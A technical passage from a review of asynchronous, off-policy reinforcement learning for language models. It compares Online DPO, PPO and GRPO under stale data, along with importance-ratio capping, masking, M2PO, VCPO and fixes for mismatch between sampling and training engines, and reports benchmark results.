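This is the same direction as Online DPO's, with a different multiplier. The multiplier here is the reward difference, which stays the same however much the policy has learned from the pair, until clipping sets the gradient to zero. Online DPO's multiplier shrinks gradually as the policy learns from the pair, and it never exceeds $\beta$. It also doesn't depend on the size of the reward difference, so one extreme score can't produce a very large update. Any of these differences could matter more than the contrast, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

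### Larger policies and larger reward models

Larger policies lost less performance as $N$ grew. This is encouraging for asynchronous training, which developers mainly want for large models. Making the reward model larger did not have the same benefit.

The evidence covers three policy sizes from one family, and the largest is small by current standards. It is also unclear why size helps, because the larger policies started with higher win rates and the same learning rate can change a large and a small model by different amounts.

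### Training one step behind

The researchers found that moderate staleness does little harm with Online DPO, so they built a system that generates and trains in parallel. It follows Cleanba, an earlier platform for asynchronous reinforcement learning that one of them, Shengyi Huang, helped create. While the trainer makes one update on a batch, the generator writes the next batch with the weights from before that update. The trainer then passes its new weights to the generator and receives the new responses.

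The first update is on-policy because its batch comes from the starting weights. Every later update uses responses that are one update old, the same age as the second mini-batch in a round with $N = 2$. This lag is therefore at the low end of the range the researchers had already tested.

On the summarization task, asynchronous Online DPO matched the synchronous results, and the 2.8-billion-parameter run was 25% faster. However, the asynchronous runs generated text with vLLM on a dedicated GPU, while the synchronous runs generated it with the much slower training library, so a synchronous system that also used vLLM would have achieved some of that speedup.

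### Using the idle hardware

Unless generation and training take equally long, the faster one still has to wait for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried one way to use the spare time when generation is faster and another when training is faster.

When generation is slower than training, the trainer can take several updates on the same mini-batch while it waits for the next. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the extra updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of generated summaries. But at all sizes, policies moved further from the starting model to reach the same win rate.

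When training is slower than generation, the generator can write more responses per prompt. In the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one, so the generator could write four summaries instead of two in almost the same total time. The trainer then applied Online DPO to only the best and worst of the four. This roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair. Chance alone explains most of that increase, because the expected gap between the best and worst of four draws from a normal distribution is 1.8 times the expected gap between two draws.

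The larger gap made learning much faster. The researchers halved the learning rate and the number of updates and still reached the same win rate, in a little over half the time of ordinary asynchronous training. They reported a total speedup of 2.5 times over synchronous training, though this again includes the difference in generation libraries. The policies also ended further from the starting model, a difference that shrank as the policy grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

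A larger divergence often means that the model has lost more of its earlier abilities or has started to exploit errors in the reward model, so a win rate on one task can make these variants look better than they are. A developer who cares only about the win rate may still accept the larger divergence.

### The chatbot and school mathematics runs

To test the method on a larger model, the researchers trained a chatbot from LLaMA 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned it on No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 human-written answers to instructions. For each prompt, they compared the human answer and three model answers in all six possible pairs, using GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each. They trained a reward model on these choices. They then trained the chatbot on 100,000 responses of up to 1,024 tokens, once synchronously and once asynchronously, one step behind, and repeated the comparison with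 PPO.

The school mathematics runs used Rho-1B, a small model trained on a large amount of mathematical text. The policy generated four solutions to each problem, and Online DPO trained it on the best and the worst. The chatbot's score below is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the human one. The mathematics score is the share of test problems the model solved on the first attempt.

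| Task and method | Before reinforcement learning | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Online DPO | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Chatbot, PPO | 31.8% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| School mathematics, Online DPO | 40.3% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

These differences are too small to matter, and too small to measure with these tests. The No Robots test set has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 57% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The gap in mathematics is about 5 problems out of 1,319. With one run of each kind, the results rule out a large loss from one step of lag, but not a loss of a few points. The divergence estimates are also close, with perplexities of 1.0916 and 1.0922 for the two mathematics runs.

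The chatbot's 57.2% win rate against human-written answers doesn't mean that people would prefer its answers. GPT-4o both labelled the data for the reward model and judged the final answers, and the trained chatbots wrote much longer answers than the humans did, at about 290 tokens compared with 180. These problems affect the synchronous and asynchronous versions about equally, so they don't weaken the comparison between the two.

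PPO did slightly worse than Online DPO and took more than twice as long, because it also has to train a value network and keep it in memory. The researchers had to lower its KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 before it worked well, and both PPO runs showed an unexplained spike in divergence. Its lower win rate may therefore be due to imperfect settings.

In the mathematics experiment, the choice of algorithm saved more time than asynchrony did. Synchronous RLOO scored 50.0% in 385 minutes. Switching to Online DPO cut the time to 218 minutes, mainly because the trainer processes only two of the four solutions. Making Online DPO asynchronous cut it further, to 129 minutes.

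### How much time asynchrony saved

The paper's abstract reports speedups of about 40% for the chatbot and 70% for mathematics. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, reports that the chatbot trained in half the time.

"Faster" can mean two things here. If a run takes 100 minutes instead of 200, it saves 50% of the time, but it works 100% faster. The published times give these figures:

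| Comparison | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Online DPO, main text | 230 min | 142 min | 38% | 62% |
| Chatbot, Online DPO, appendix | 213 min | 154 min | 28% | 38% |
| Chatbot, PPO | 507 min | 446 min | 12% | 14% |
| School mathematics, Online DPO | 218 min | 129 min | 41% | 69% |

The paper's main text and appendix give different times for what appear to be the same two chatbot runs, since the win rates and response lengths are identical. The main text's times work out to a 38% saving in time, while the appendix's times, by coincidence, work out to a 38% increase in speed.

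The measured step times support the appendix's figures. The run had 233 steps, which took 54 seconds each when synchronous and 39 when asynchronous. The total times would therefore be about 209 and 151 minutes, close to the appendix's 213 and 154. An asynchronous run of 142 minutes would need steps of about 37 seconds, shorter than the measured 39. Based on the appendix's times, asynchrony probably increased the chatbot's training speed by 38%, saving 28% of the time. The mathematics figure is also an increase in speed, so it is comparable with the 38%.

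For PPO, a caption also lists asynchronous training as 38% faster, but the times in the table imply only 14%. The smaller figure makes sense because running generation and training at the same time can save at most the duration of the shorter job, which for the chatbot is generation. Generation takes about 21 seconds per step, or 82 minutes over the run, with either algorithm. Asynchrony saved nearly the same amount of time with Online DPO (59 minutes) and PPO (61 minutes), but the percentage is smaller for PPO because its training takes much longer.

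Overhead kept all of these gains below the ideal. Perfect overlap would have saved 21 seconds per chatbot step, but the actual saving was 15. In mathematics it was 10.4 seconds out of a possible 12.6. Besides Python's limit of one running thread, the suspected cause is the transfer of new weights to the generator. Sending them less often would reduce this overhead, but the generator would then write several mini-batches with the same weights, which would increase staleness.

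### Comparison with a better synchronous system

The synchronous chatbot run is a weak baseline because it always leaves either one GPU or seven GPUs idle. If all eight GPUs generated first and then trained, training would take about 33 × 7/8 = 29 seconds, leaving 10 seconds before the step became as long as the asynchronous one. In that time, the eight GPUs would have to switch between the two jobs and generate the batch that a single GPU generates in 21 seconds. That seems achievable, and the data would be fully on-policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous libraries probably outperform their system.

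They reply that such libraries are hard to build and harder to maintain. NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, which they consider perhaps the best of them, converts the model between a training library and a generation library during the run. Keeping both in memory slows training. Each new version of the generation library also requires more integration work. NeMo-Aligner's developers spent a month and a half moving to version 0.13, and version 0.14 came out the same week. An asynchronous system can run the generation library as a separate process and simply replace it.

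This argument is somewhat weaker now. Piché and colleagues describe veRL, an open-source library that switches quickly between generation and training on the same GPUs. Developers can also share GPUs between the two jobs and still train asynchronously. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes such a system, which interrupts unfinished rollouts to start training once enough samples are ready. DeepSeek now uses asynchronous training for nearly all of its reinforcement learning, mainly so that a few long responses don't delay the rest.

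### Later tests and adoption

With long responses, generation now takes most of the time. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open reasoning model that overlaps generation and training in the same way, a typical step needed 1,000 seconds of generation and 125 of training, so overlapping them can save at most 11% of the time. Most of the improvement came from faster generation. In a two-node benchmark, the original system produced 881 tokens per second. Filling each free slot in the batch immediately raised this to 975, and better handling of threads raised it to 1,358. Loading new weights without waiting for responses in progress to finish raised it to 2,949.

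A system that also avoids waiting for the slowest response can train more than twice as fast as a synchronous one. *MOLT* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 12,000 updates in 69 hours asynchronously, compared with 165 hours synchronously, a 2.4-fold speedup. Halfway through training, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.8% for the asynchronous run and 48.9% for the synchronous run. This supports the finding that asynchrony need not reduce quality, in a run with far more updates than any of the original experiments.

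The results on Online DPO have had some independent support. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the generator received new weights. The instruction-following scores are win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses another language model as the judge:

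| Method and updates between deliveries of weights | Mathematics (Math500) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, 100 | 58.9% | too unstable |
| DPO, 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, 5 | not reported | 78.7% |
| DPO, 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

In mathematics, DPO with weights up to 99 updates old did as well as DPO with fresh weights, and both clearly beat offline training. In instruction following, refreshing the weights every 10 updates worked well, but every 100 was too unstable, although the researchers note that this could depend on their settings. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 updates were a full pass through the data.

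DPO was also unstable by default. Training often diverged suddenly until the researchers increased a small constant in the optimiser that limits its steps when gradients are close to zero. In mathematics, responses could also suddenly get shorter, and rewards fell too, if the reference model in the loss stayed frozen instead of being replaced when the generator's weights were.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on-policy, so their experiments don't show whether DPO tolerates staleness better than GRPO. *ReNCE* (2026) also warns against reading too much into the near-tie between DPO and GRPO, because both had modest scores on Math500, below 60%. The method it proposes outperformed Online DPO on reasoning tasks. Online DPO may be robust to old data without being the best choice when the data is fresh.

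Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, also report that staleness hurts PPO. Training with a staleness of 5 took more steps to reach a given reward and produced a worse final model. Their system starts processing each response with the reward model while the policy is still generating it, and carries a few slow responses over to later steps. PPO ran 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast this way as it did in a popular training library, with similar rewards. The system still allows a little staleness, but it carries over fewer responses when rewards stop improving.

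Developers adopted the overlapping schedule more widely than Online DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), an early large project to use it, trained with PPO on responses from one step earlier. *DR Tulu* (2025) used the same one-step lag with GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter web research agent. The study's other schedule, which makes several updates per generation round, is also common. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* calls it the default for asynchronous training and lists Qwen3 among its users, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* has since extended it from 64 updates per round to 1,024. PPO and GRPO both multiply gradients by importance ratios, so how well they tolerate old data depends on how the trainer handles ratios far from 1.

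## Capping, masking and clipping ratios: variance against bias

Importance ratios give the right gradient on average over many batches, but each update uses only one batch. If a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, the product of those ratios, called the sequence ratio, is about 21,000. Sequence ratios average 1 over the old policy's responses, so a ratio that large must be balanced by many close to 0. A batch containing that response produces a huge update from it alone, and most other batches produce almost no update.

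Trainers therefore shrink or drop extreme ratios. This makes the gradient less noisy (lower variance) but wrong on average (biased).

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much a few large ratios dominate a batch. It is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ when expressed as a number of samples rather than a fraction of the batch.

Suppose one of ten rollouts has a ratio of 10 and the other nine have a ratio of 1. The ratios sum to 19 and their squares sum to 109, so the effective sample size is 19²/109 = 3.3. The rollout with the ratio of 10 supplies 53% of the total weight. If its ratio were 21,000, the effective sample size would be 1.0.

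*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the variance of the weighted gradient as the variance of a single rollout's gradient divided by the ESS. The approximation holds when large ratios don't tend to coincide with unusual gradients. The ten rollouts then give an estimate about as noisy as 3.3 fresh ones would.

Long responses make this much worse. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most token probabilities have changed by only a few percent. For responses of $T$ tokens, the effective sample size is then about $e^{-0.0025T}$ times the actual number of responses, which is 8% at 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, it takes about 22,000 responses from the old policy to match the information in one fresh response. The exact correction is still right on average, but no batch of practical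 size gives an estimate close to that average.

A batch can have a high effective sample size and still be bad. If all 500 samples in a batch are copies of one wrong answer, and the batch misses a rare right answer, the ratios are all equal and the effective sample size is 500.

### Capping and masking

Capping, or truncated importance sampling, replaces a ratio $w$ with $\min(w, c)$. Masking, or masked importance sampling, leaves out a sample whose ratio lies outside an allowed range. Both can act on token or sequence ratios.

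The table applies them, and PPO's clipping, to the ten rollouts and to the two-answer example with a baseline of 0.5. In that example, the right answer A has a ratio of 1.6, the wrong answer B has a ratio of 0.4, and the true gradient is 0.16. The upper limit is 1.2 throughout, and PPO also has a lower limit of 0.8.

| Rule | Weight | ESS of the ten rollouts | Gradient in the two-answer example |
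|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | $w$ | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Capping | $\min(w, 1.2)$ | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| Masking | $w$, or 0 if $w$ is above 1.2 | 9 | 0.08 |
| PPO clipping | $w$, or 0 if the policy has already moved far enough in the favoured direction | 9 if the heavy rollout has a positive advantage, 3.3 if negative | 0 |

Capping keeps at least part of every sample's contribution, while masking removes the samples whose probability has risen most since the old policy generated them. In this example, that removes every copy of the right answer. Masking is also abrupt. With a limit of 2, a response with a ratio of 1.99 counts almost double, and one with a ratio of 2.01 doesn't count at all.

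V-trace, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018 with the game-playing system IMPALA, is an earlier correction that uses capping. It estimates future reward from old episodes using capped ratios. Its bias is known exactly, because the estimates converge to the value of a policy between the old policy $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi$, with probabilities proportional to $\min(c\,\mu, \pi)$, where $c$ is the cap. In the two-answer example, a cap of 1.2 gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.2, so V-trace evaluates a policy that chooses A with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. A lower cap moves this policy closer to the old one.

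*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), a guide to the veRL training library, gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for token ratios and 2 to 10 for sequence ratios. Li recommends capping when the mismatch is moderate, because every response still contributes, and masking when the mismatch is severe or the high-ratio samples are probably garbage. Masking by sequence ratio is more likely to remove long responses. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the sequence ratio is 1.1 after 100 tokens and 2.7 after 1,000, so a limit of 2 removes only the longer response.

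Neither capping nor masking reliably prevented collapse when Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on school mathematics with a lag of up to 12 updates. They tried both methods on token, sequence and length-normalized ratios, with limits of 2 and 8. Capping sequence ratios at 8 delayed collapse longest, while masking sequence ratios removed nearly all responses at both limits and left almost nothing to learn from. Adding a small KL penalty to the reward did not prevent collapse either, and it lowered the best accuracy.

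The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing an older type of GPU, on which engine mismatch is larger and can cause collapse even without any lag. The numbers therefore don't show how much of the failure came from staleness.

### One normalized ratio per response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, propose a different remedy, GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. It takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios:

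$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 give $s = 1.01$ instead of 21,000. PPO's clipping then applies to $s$, so a response keeps or loses its gradient as a whole.

Their stronger arguments against token ratios are that the reward belongs to the whole response, and that unequal token weights add noise that accumulates over long responses. They also argue that importance sampling works only when averaged over many samples, while the trainer has only one from each next-token distribution. This is not convincing as stated, because a weighted estimate from one sample is noisy but unbiased, and the trainer averages over a whole batch.

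Because of the root, $s$ no longer corrects for the change of policy. In the experiments, the clipping band ran from 0.9997 to 1.0004. A 10,000-token response with $s = 1.0004$ has a sequence ratio of about 55, but GSPO weights it by 1.0004. GSPO hardly reweights responses inside the band, so its benefit probably comes from excluding others. Yao and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by removing the weights and keeping the sequence-level clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

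Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained the same type of model with four updates per round of rollouts. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet learned more from the same compute. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a single update changed about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response. This made token ratios change sharply, and GRPO converged only when the trainer reused the old policy's choices of subnetworks, while GSPO converged without reusing them.

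*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that one ratio for all tokens hides differences between them and that such tight bands may restrict learning too much. The second concern matters more with old data, because the original experiments had a lag of at most three updates.

TETPO, a method from Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, replaces each sequence ratio $w$ with $w^\alpha$. It sets $\alpha$ from the data, using the largest value between 0 and 1 that reaches a target effective sample size for the group. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ten rollouts have weights of 3.16 and 1, and an effective sample size of 7.8. The bias again shifts the target towards the old policy, here to a distribution proportional to $\pi^\alpha\mu^{1-\alpha}$. In three runs per method with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a lag of 32, TETPO averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.0%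 for GSPO and 34.2% for GRPO.

### DeepSeek's mask for failed responses

DeepSeek masks whole responses too, but only failed ones. The rule in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Off-Policy Sequence Masking, drops a response from the policy gradient if

$$\hat A < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold that the developer sets. The average is large when the current policy has become much less likely than the sampler to write the response. DeepSeek uses the log-probabilities that its inference software returned, so the measure includes engine mismatch as well as staleness.

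DeepSeek justifies the asymmetry by saying that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas failed responses far from its current behaviour can mislead or destabilise training. This fits the analysis by Le Roux and colleagues, in which uncorrected training on old data can lower a failed response's log-probability without limit. The effect of training on a successful response is limited because the response's probability cannot exceed 1.

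Exact importance sampling would also give these responses almost no weight. If the average log difference is 0.05 over 1,000 tokens, the sequence ratio is $e^{-50}$, effectively zero. But a typical token ratio is still about 0.95, so GRPO would apply almost the full penalty. PPO's clipping doesn't reliably prevent this, because a token only slightly less likely than before stays inside the band. The response may also contain a few tokens that have become more likely, and PPO doesn't cap their ratios when the advantage is negative. DeepSeek's mask removes all of these tokens.

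The mask also introduces bias. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so dropping failures leaves a positive sum. This acts like a positive constant added to the advantages, which pulls the policy towards the sampler. Here that pull probably helps stability but reduces learning somewhat. DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs, but gives no measurements. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* independently supports masking by tracing failures on old data to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages.

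### Limiting the second moment

PPO applies the same clipping range to every token's importance ratio, and more ratios reach the limits of that range when the data is older. *BAPO* (2025) found that as staleness increased, GRPO clipped more tokens, the policy's entropy fell faster, and training became less stable.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, examined 90 million training tokens at a lag of 256 updates and found that the tokens with ratios far from 1 tended to be those the model was unsure about. The most frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a step in the reasoning. Clipping therefore removes much of what the model could learn from an old response.

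Their method, M2PO, limits the batch as a whole. It calculates the second moment of the logarithms of the token ratios,

$$\hat M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\log r_i)^2$$

and masks the token with the largest value, then the next largest, until the average of the rest is at most 0.04. Only tokens that PPO might clip count, meaning those whose probability has already moved in the direction the advantage favours. The square prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling, as they can in an estimate of the KL divergence. If no ratio exceeds $R$ or falls below $1/R$, the variance of the token ratios is at most $R^2$ times the second moment.

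The limit of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22, close to the edges of PPO's usual band, but M2PO applies it to the average rather than to each token. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1.05 and one has a ratio of 3, the second moment is 0.014, so M2PO keeps all 100.

To test it, the researchers stored each batch of rollouts and trained on it once, 256 to 259 updates later. For the first 256 updates, the data came from the untrained starting model. They trained six models on mathematics and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks:

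| Model | GRPO, lag of 0 to 3 | GRPO, lag of 256 | GSPO, lag of 256 | M2PO, lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | not reported | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | not reported | 52.6% |

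M2PO matched GRPO on nearly fresh data in every case. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it masked 0.06% of tokens, while GRPO clipped 1.22% at the same lag. GSPO stayed stable but lost accuracy.

These results don't rule out harm from staleness, because the fresh-data runs used GRPO, and M2PO might have scored even higher on fresh data. The researchers also reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the same benchmarks, which would hide a decline late in training.

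Other groups had less success with M2PO. In Huang and colleagues' school mathematics runs, it collapsed at a lag of up to 12, sometimes after masking nearly all the tokens it could. They suspect this happened because their queue mixed rollouts of different ages, whereas rollouts in the original experiment all had about the same lag. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues saw M2PO peak and then decline at a lag of 32, though with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it still scored 8 points above GRPO. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a method that beat M2PO by 1.4 points.

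### Scaling the learning rate

Huang and colleagues noticed that the effective sample size fell shortly before training collapsed, ahead of the jump in KL divergence and the drop in reward. Their method, VCPO, responds by taking a smaller step whenever the batch is unreliable. It multiplies the learning rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same fraction measured once on fresh data. The ten rollouts have a fraction of 0.33, so if the fresh-data value is 1, the learning rate falls to 58% of normal. The square root comes from a common rule for adjusting the learning rate of the Adam optimiser to the batch size.

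VCPO also chooses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^\star = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Responses with large ratios and large gradients cause most of the noise, so they have the most influence on the baseline. Calculating the baseline adds 19% to the training time of a step. VCPO still caps sequence ratios at 8, which keeps that bias, but it measures the effective sample size with the uncapped ratios.

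The researchers compared it with synchronous training on three tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

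In the last task, the model could make up to five tool calls and write about 12,000 tokens per episode. VCPO took about 42 hours on four GPUs, compared with 105 for synchronous training. It was 2.5 times as fast overall because each step was about 1.8 times as fast and it reached the target in 220 steps instead of 300. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy means little.

Training with capping alone collapsed in that task even at a lag of 2, after a brief spike in the gradient. On the MATH task, VCPO remained stable up to a lag of 128. Keeping the learning rate at a tenth of its normal value throughout made capped training more stable, but the model learned slowly and ended at a lower accuracy.

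### Capping a group's average ratio

Scaling the whole step leaves open how to weight the responses within it. He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, cap the average sequence ratio $\bar\rho$ of the responses to one prompt. If the average exceeds $1+\epsilon$, group-mass capping multiplies all ratios in the group by the same factor:

$$\hat\rho_i = \rho_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{1+\epsilon}{\bar\rho}\right)$$

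If the ten rollouts belong to one group and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the average ratio of 1.9 exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the ratios of 10 and 1 are scaled down to 6.3 and 0.63. This shrinks the group's gradient without changing its direction. The effective sample size stays at 3.3, so the method limits how far a group can move the policy but not how much one response dominates the group.

Capping a group's average ratio introduces less bias as the group grows. Exact ratios average 1 over the old policy's responses, so the average of a large group is usually close to 1 and rarely needs a cap. Capping or masking each response separately introduces the same bias however many responses there are.

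The convergence proof follows the bias back to the lag. The bias of an update is at most proportional to the ratio mass that the cap removes. That mass is limited by the KL divergence between the current and old policies, which in turn grows at most with the square of the distance the weights have moved. With a step size of $\eta$ and a lag of $\tau$ updates, this distance is at most proportional to $\eta\tau$. The squared bias is therefore at most proportional to $\eta^4\tau^4$, and after $N$ updates the average squared gradient is of order

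$$\frac{1}{N\eta} + \eta\,(1+\epsilon) + K\,m_4\,\eta^4, \qquad K = \frac{(1+\epsilon)^3}{\left(\ln(1+2\epsilon)\right)^2}$$

where $m_4$ is the average fourth power of the lag. With suitable settings, lag doesn't slow the order of convergence as long as $m_4$ grows no faster than $N^{3/2}$. Masking single responses with large ratios gives a similar bound with a worse last term. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, its coefficient is about 460 times as large.

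Proving that gradients approach zero doesn't prove that the model is good. The proof also assumes that training uses plain gradient steps instead of Adam, that every token has a minimum probability, and that the system doesn't discard late rollouts. The factor of 460 is the ratio of two upper bounds, and the measured differences are much smaller.

He and colleagues simulated an asynchronous system in which longer responses arrived later, with an average lag of about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others. These are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, with several sampled answers per problem:

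| Qwen3 model | GRPO | VCPO | Masking of large sequence ratios | Group-mass capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 21.6% | 38.8% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| 4 billion | 28.0% | 33.6% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 36.1% | 43.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came from handling sequence ratios in some way, and simple masking achieved much of it. When the model gave its most probable answer, masking was slightly ahead at 4 billion parameters, 61.5% to 60.6%. VCPO did worse than masking on the two larger models, perhaps because it takes very small steps when the lag is this long. Masking sequence ratios had failed in Huang and colleagues' test at a far shorter lag, so the ranking of these methods depends on the set-up.

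### When less noise is worth the bias

A common defence of these methods is that a biased estimate with less noise is better than an unbiased one. For a single batch, this is often true by the usual measure, mean squared error (squared bias plus variance).

If the old policy gives answer A with probability 0.001 and the current policy gives it with probability 0.8, A has a ratio of 800. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. From batches of 500 old answers, the exact estimate of the current policy's average reward has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.13. Capping the ratio at 8 reduces the mean to 0.008 and the standard deviation to 0.01. The capped estimate has the lower mean squared error, 0.63 against 1.28, even though it misses almost all of the reward from A. With three batches, the exact estimate has the lower error, because averaging reduces its noise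 but not the capped estimate's bias.

The same distinction appears in training. He and colleagues prove a general bound for an update $g_n$ with bias $b_n$, written here with constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_n)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{\eta N} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\left(C_2\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|g_n\|^2 + C_3\,\mathbb{E}\|b_n\|^2\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ multiplies the noise term but not the bias term. A developer can therefore reduce the effect of noise with a lower learning rate and more updates, but neither change reduces the effect of a constant bias.

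Zheng, Zhao and Chen tested the trade-off by removing clipping at a lag of 256. The unclipped runs learned much faster than clipped GRPO, sometimes as fast as training on fresh data, but then collapsed. Clipped GRPO remained stable but finished 2.6 to 10.6 points below its fresh-data result. Training therefore needed some limit on the ratios, but the usual clipping removed far more than stability required. The unclipped runs were still biased, because they used token ratios, which don't correct for prefixes having come from the old policy.

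Bias does little harm when its direction changes from batch to batch, or when fresh rollouts soon replace the old ones. Once the current policy starts generating, about 80% of new answers are A, their ratios are close to 1, and the cap no longer affects them. Bias accumulates when every batch is old and the rule removes the same kind of sample each time, such as rare correct answers or the uncertain tokens that begin a new line of reasoning. The policy then explores less, so later batches contain fewer of those samples, and a better correction cannot restore responses that the model no longer writes.

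## Separating policy lag from differences between software engines

An importance ratio can be far from 1 because the policy has been updated since sampling, or because the sampling and training engines compute different probabilities from the same weights. Capping or masking the ratio treats both causes alike, although the first is a result of learning and the second is an error.

With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ again standing for the old weights as the trainer computes them, the ratio splits into two factors:

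$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{lag}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}$$

Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.5, the trainer gives it 0.4 with the same weights, and later updates raise the trainer's probability to 0.58. The mismatch factor is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the lag factor is 0.58/0.4 = 1.45. The total ratio is their product, 1.16, which is within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 even though training has raised the token's probability by 45%.

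Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* that the factors for policy lag and engine differences need different limits. PPO's clipping stops an update only in the direction that the advantage favours, which suits policy lag. An engine error is equally bad in both directions, so its limit should be symmetric, and it can be much tighter. A single limit for both factors would block a lot of learning if it were tight enough to catch engine errors, and would let those errors through if it were looser.

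### Where engine mismatch comes from

Computers round the result of every floating-point operation, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which a GPU adds the numbers. Inference and training libraries add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels (the small programs that run each operation on the GPU). *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that even a single kernel can return different values for the same input when the batch size changes, because the GPU then divides the work differently.

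Differences between the engines barely affect most tokens. In that study's runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average difference between the two log-probabilities was small, but the largest in a batch was sometimes close to 1. A difference of 1 means that one engine assigns the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports a more extreme case from reinforcement learning on Meituan's model for text, images and audio. One or a few tokens in a response could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average.

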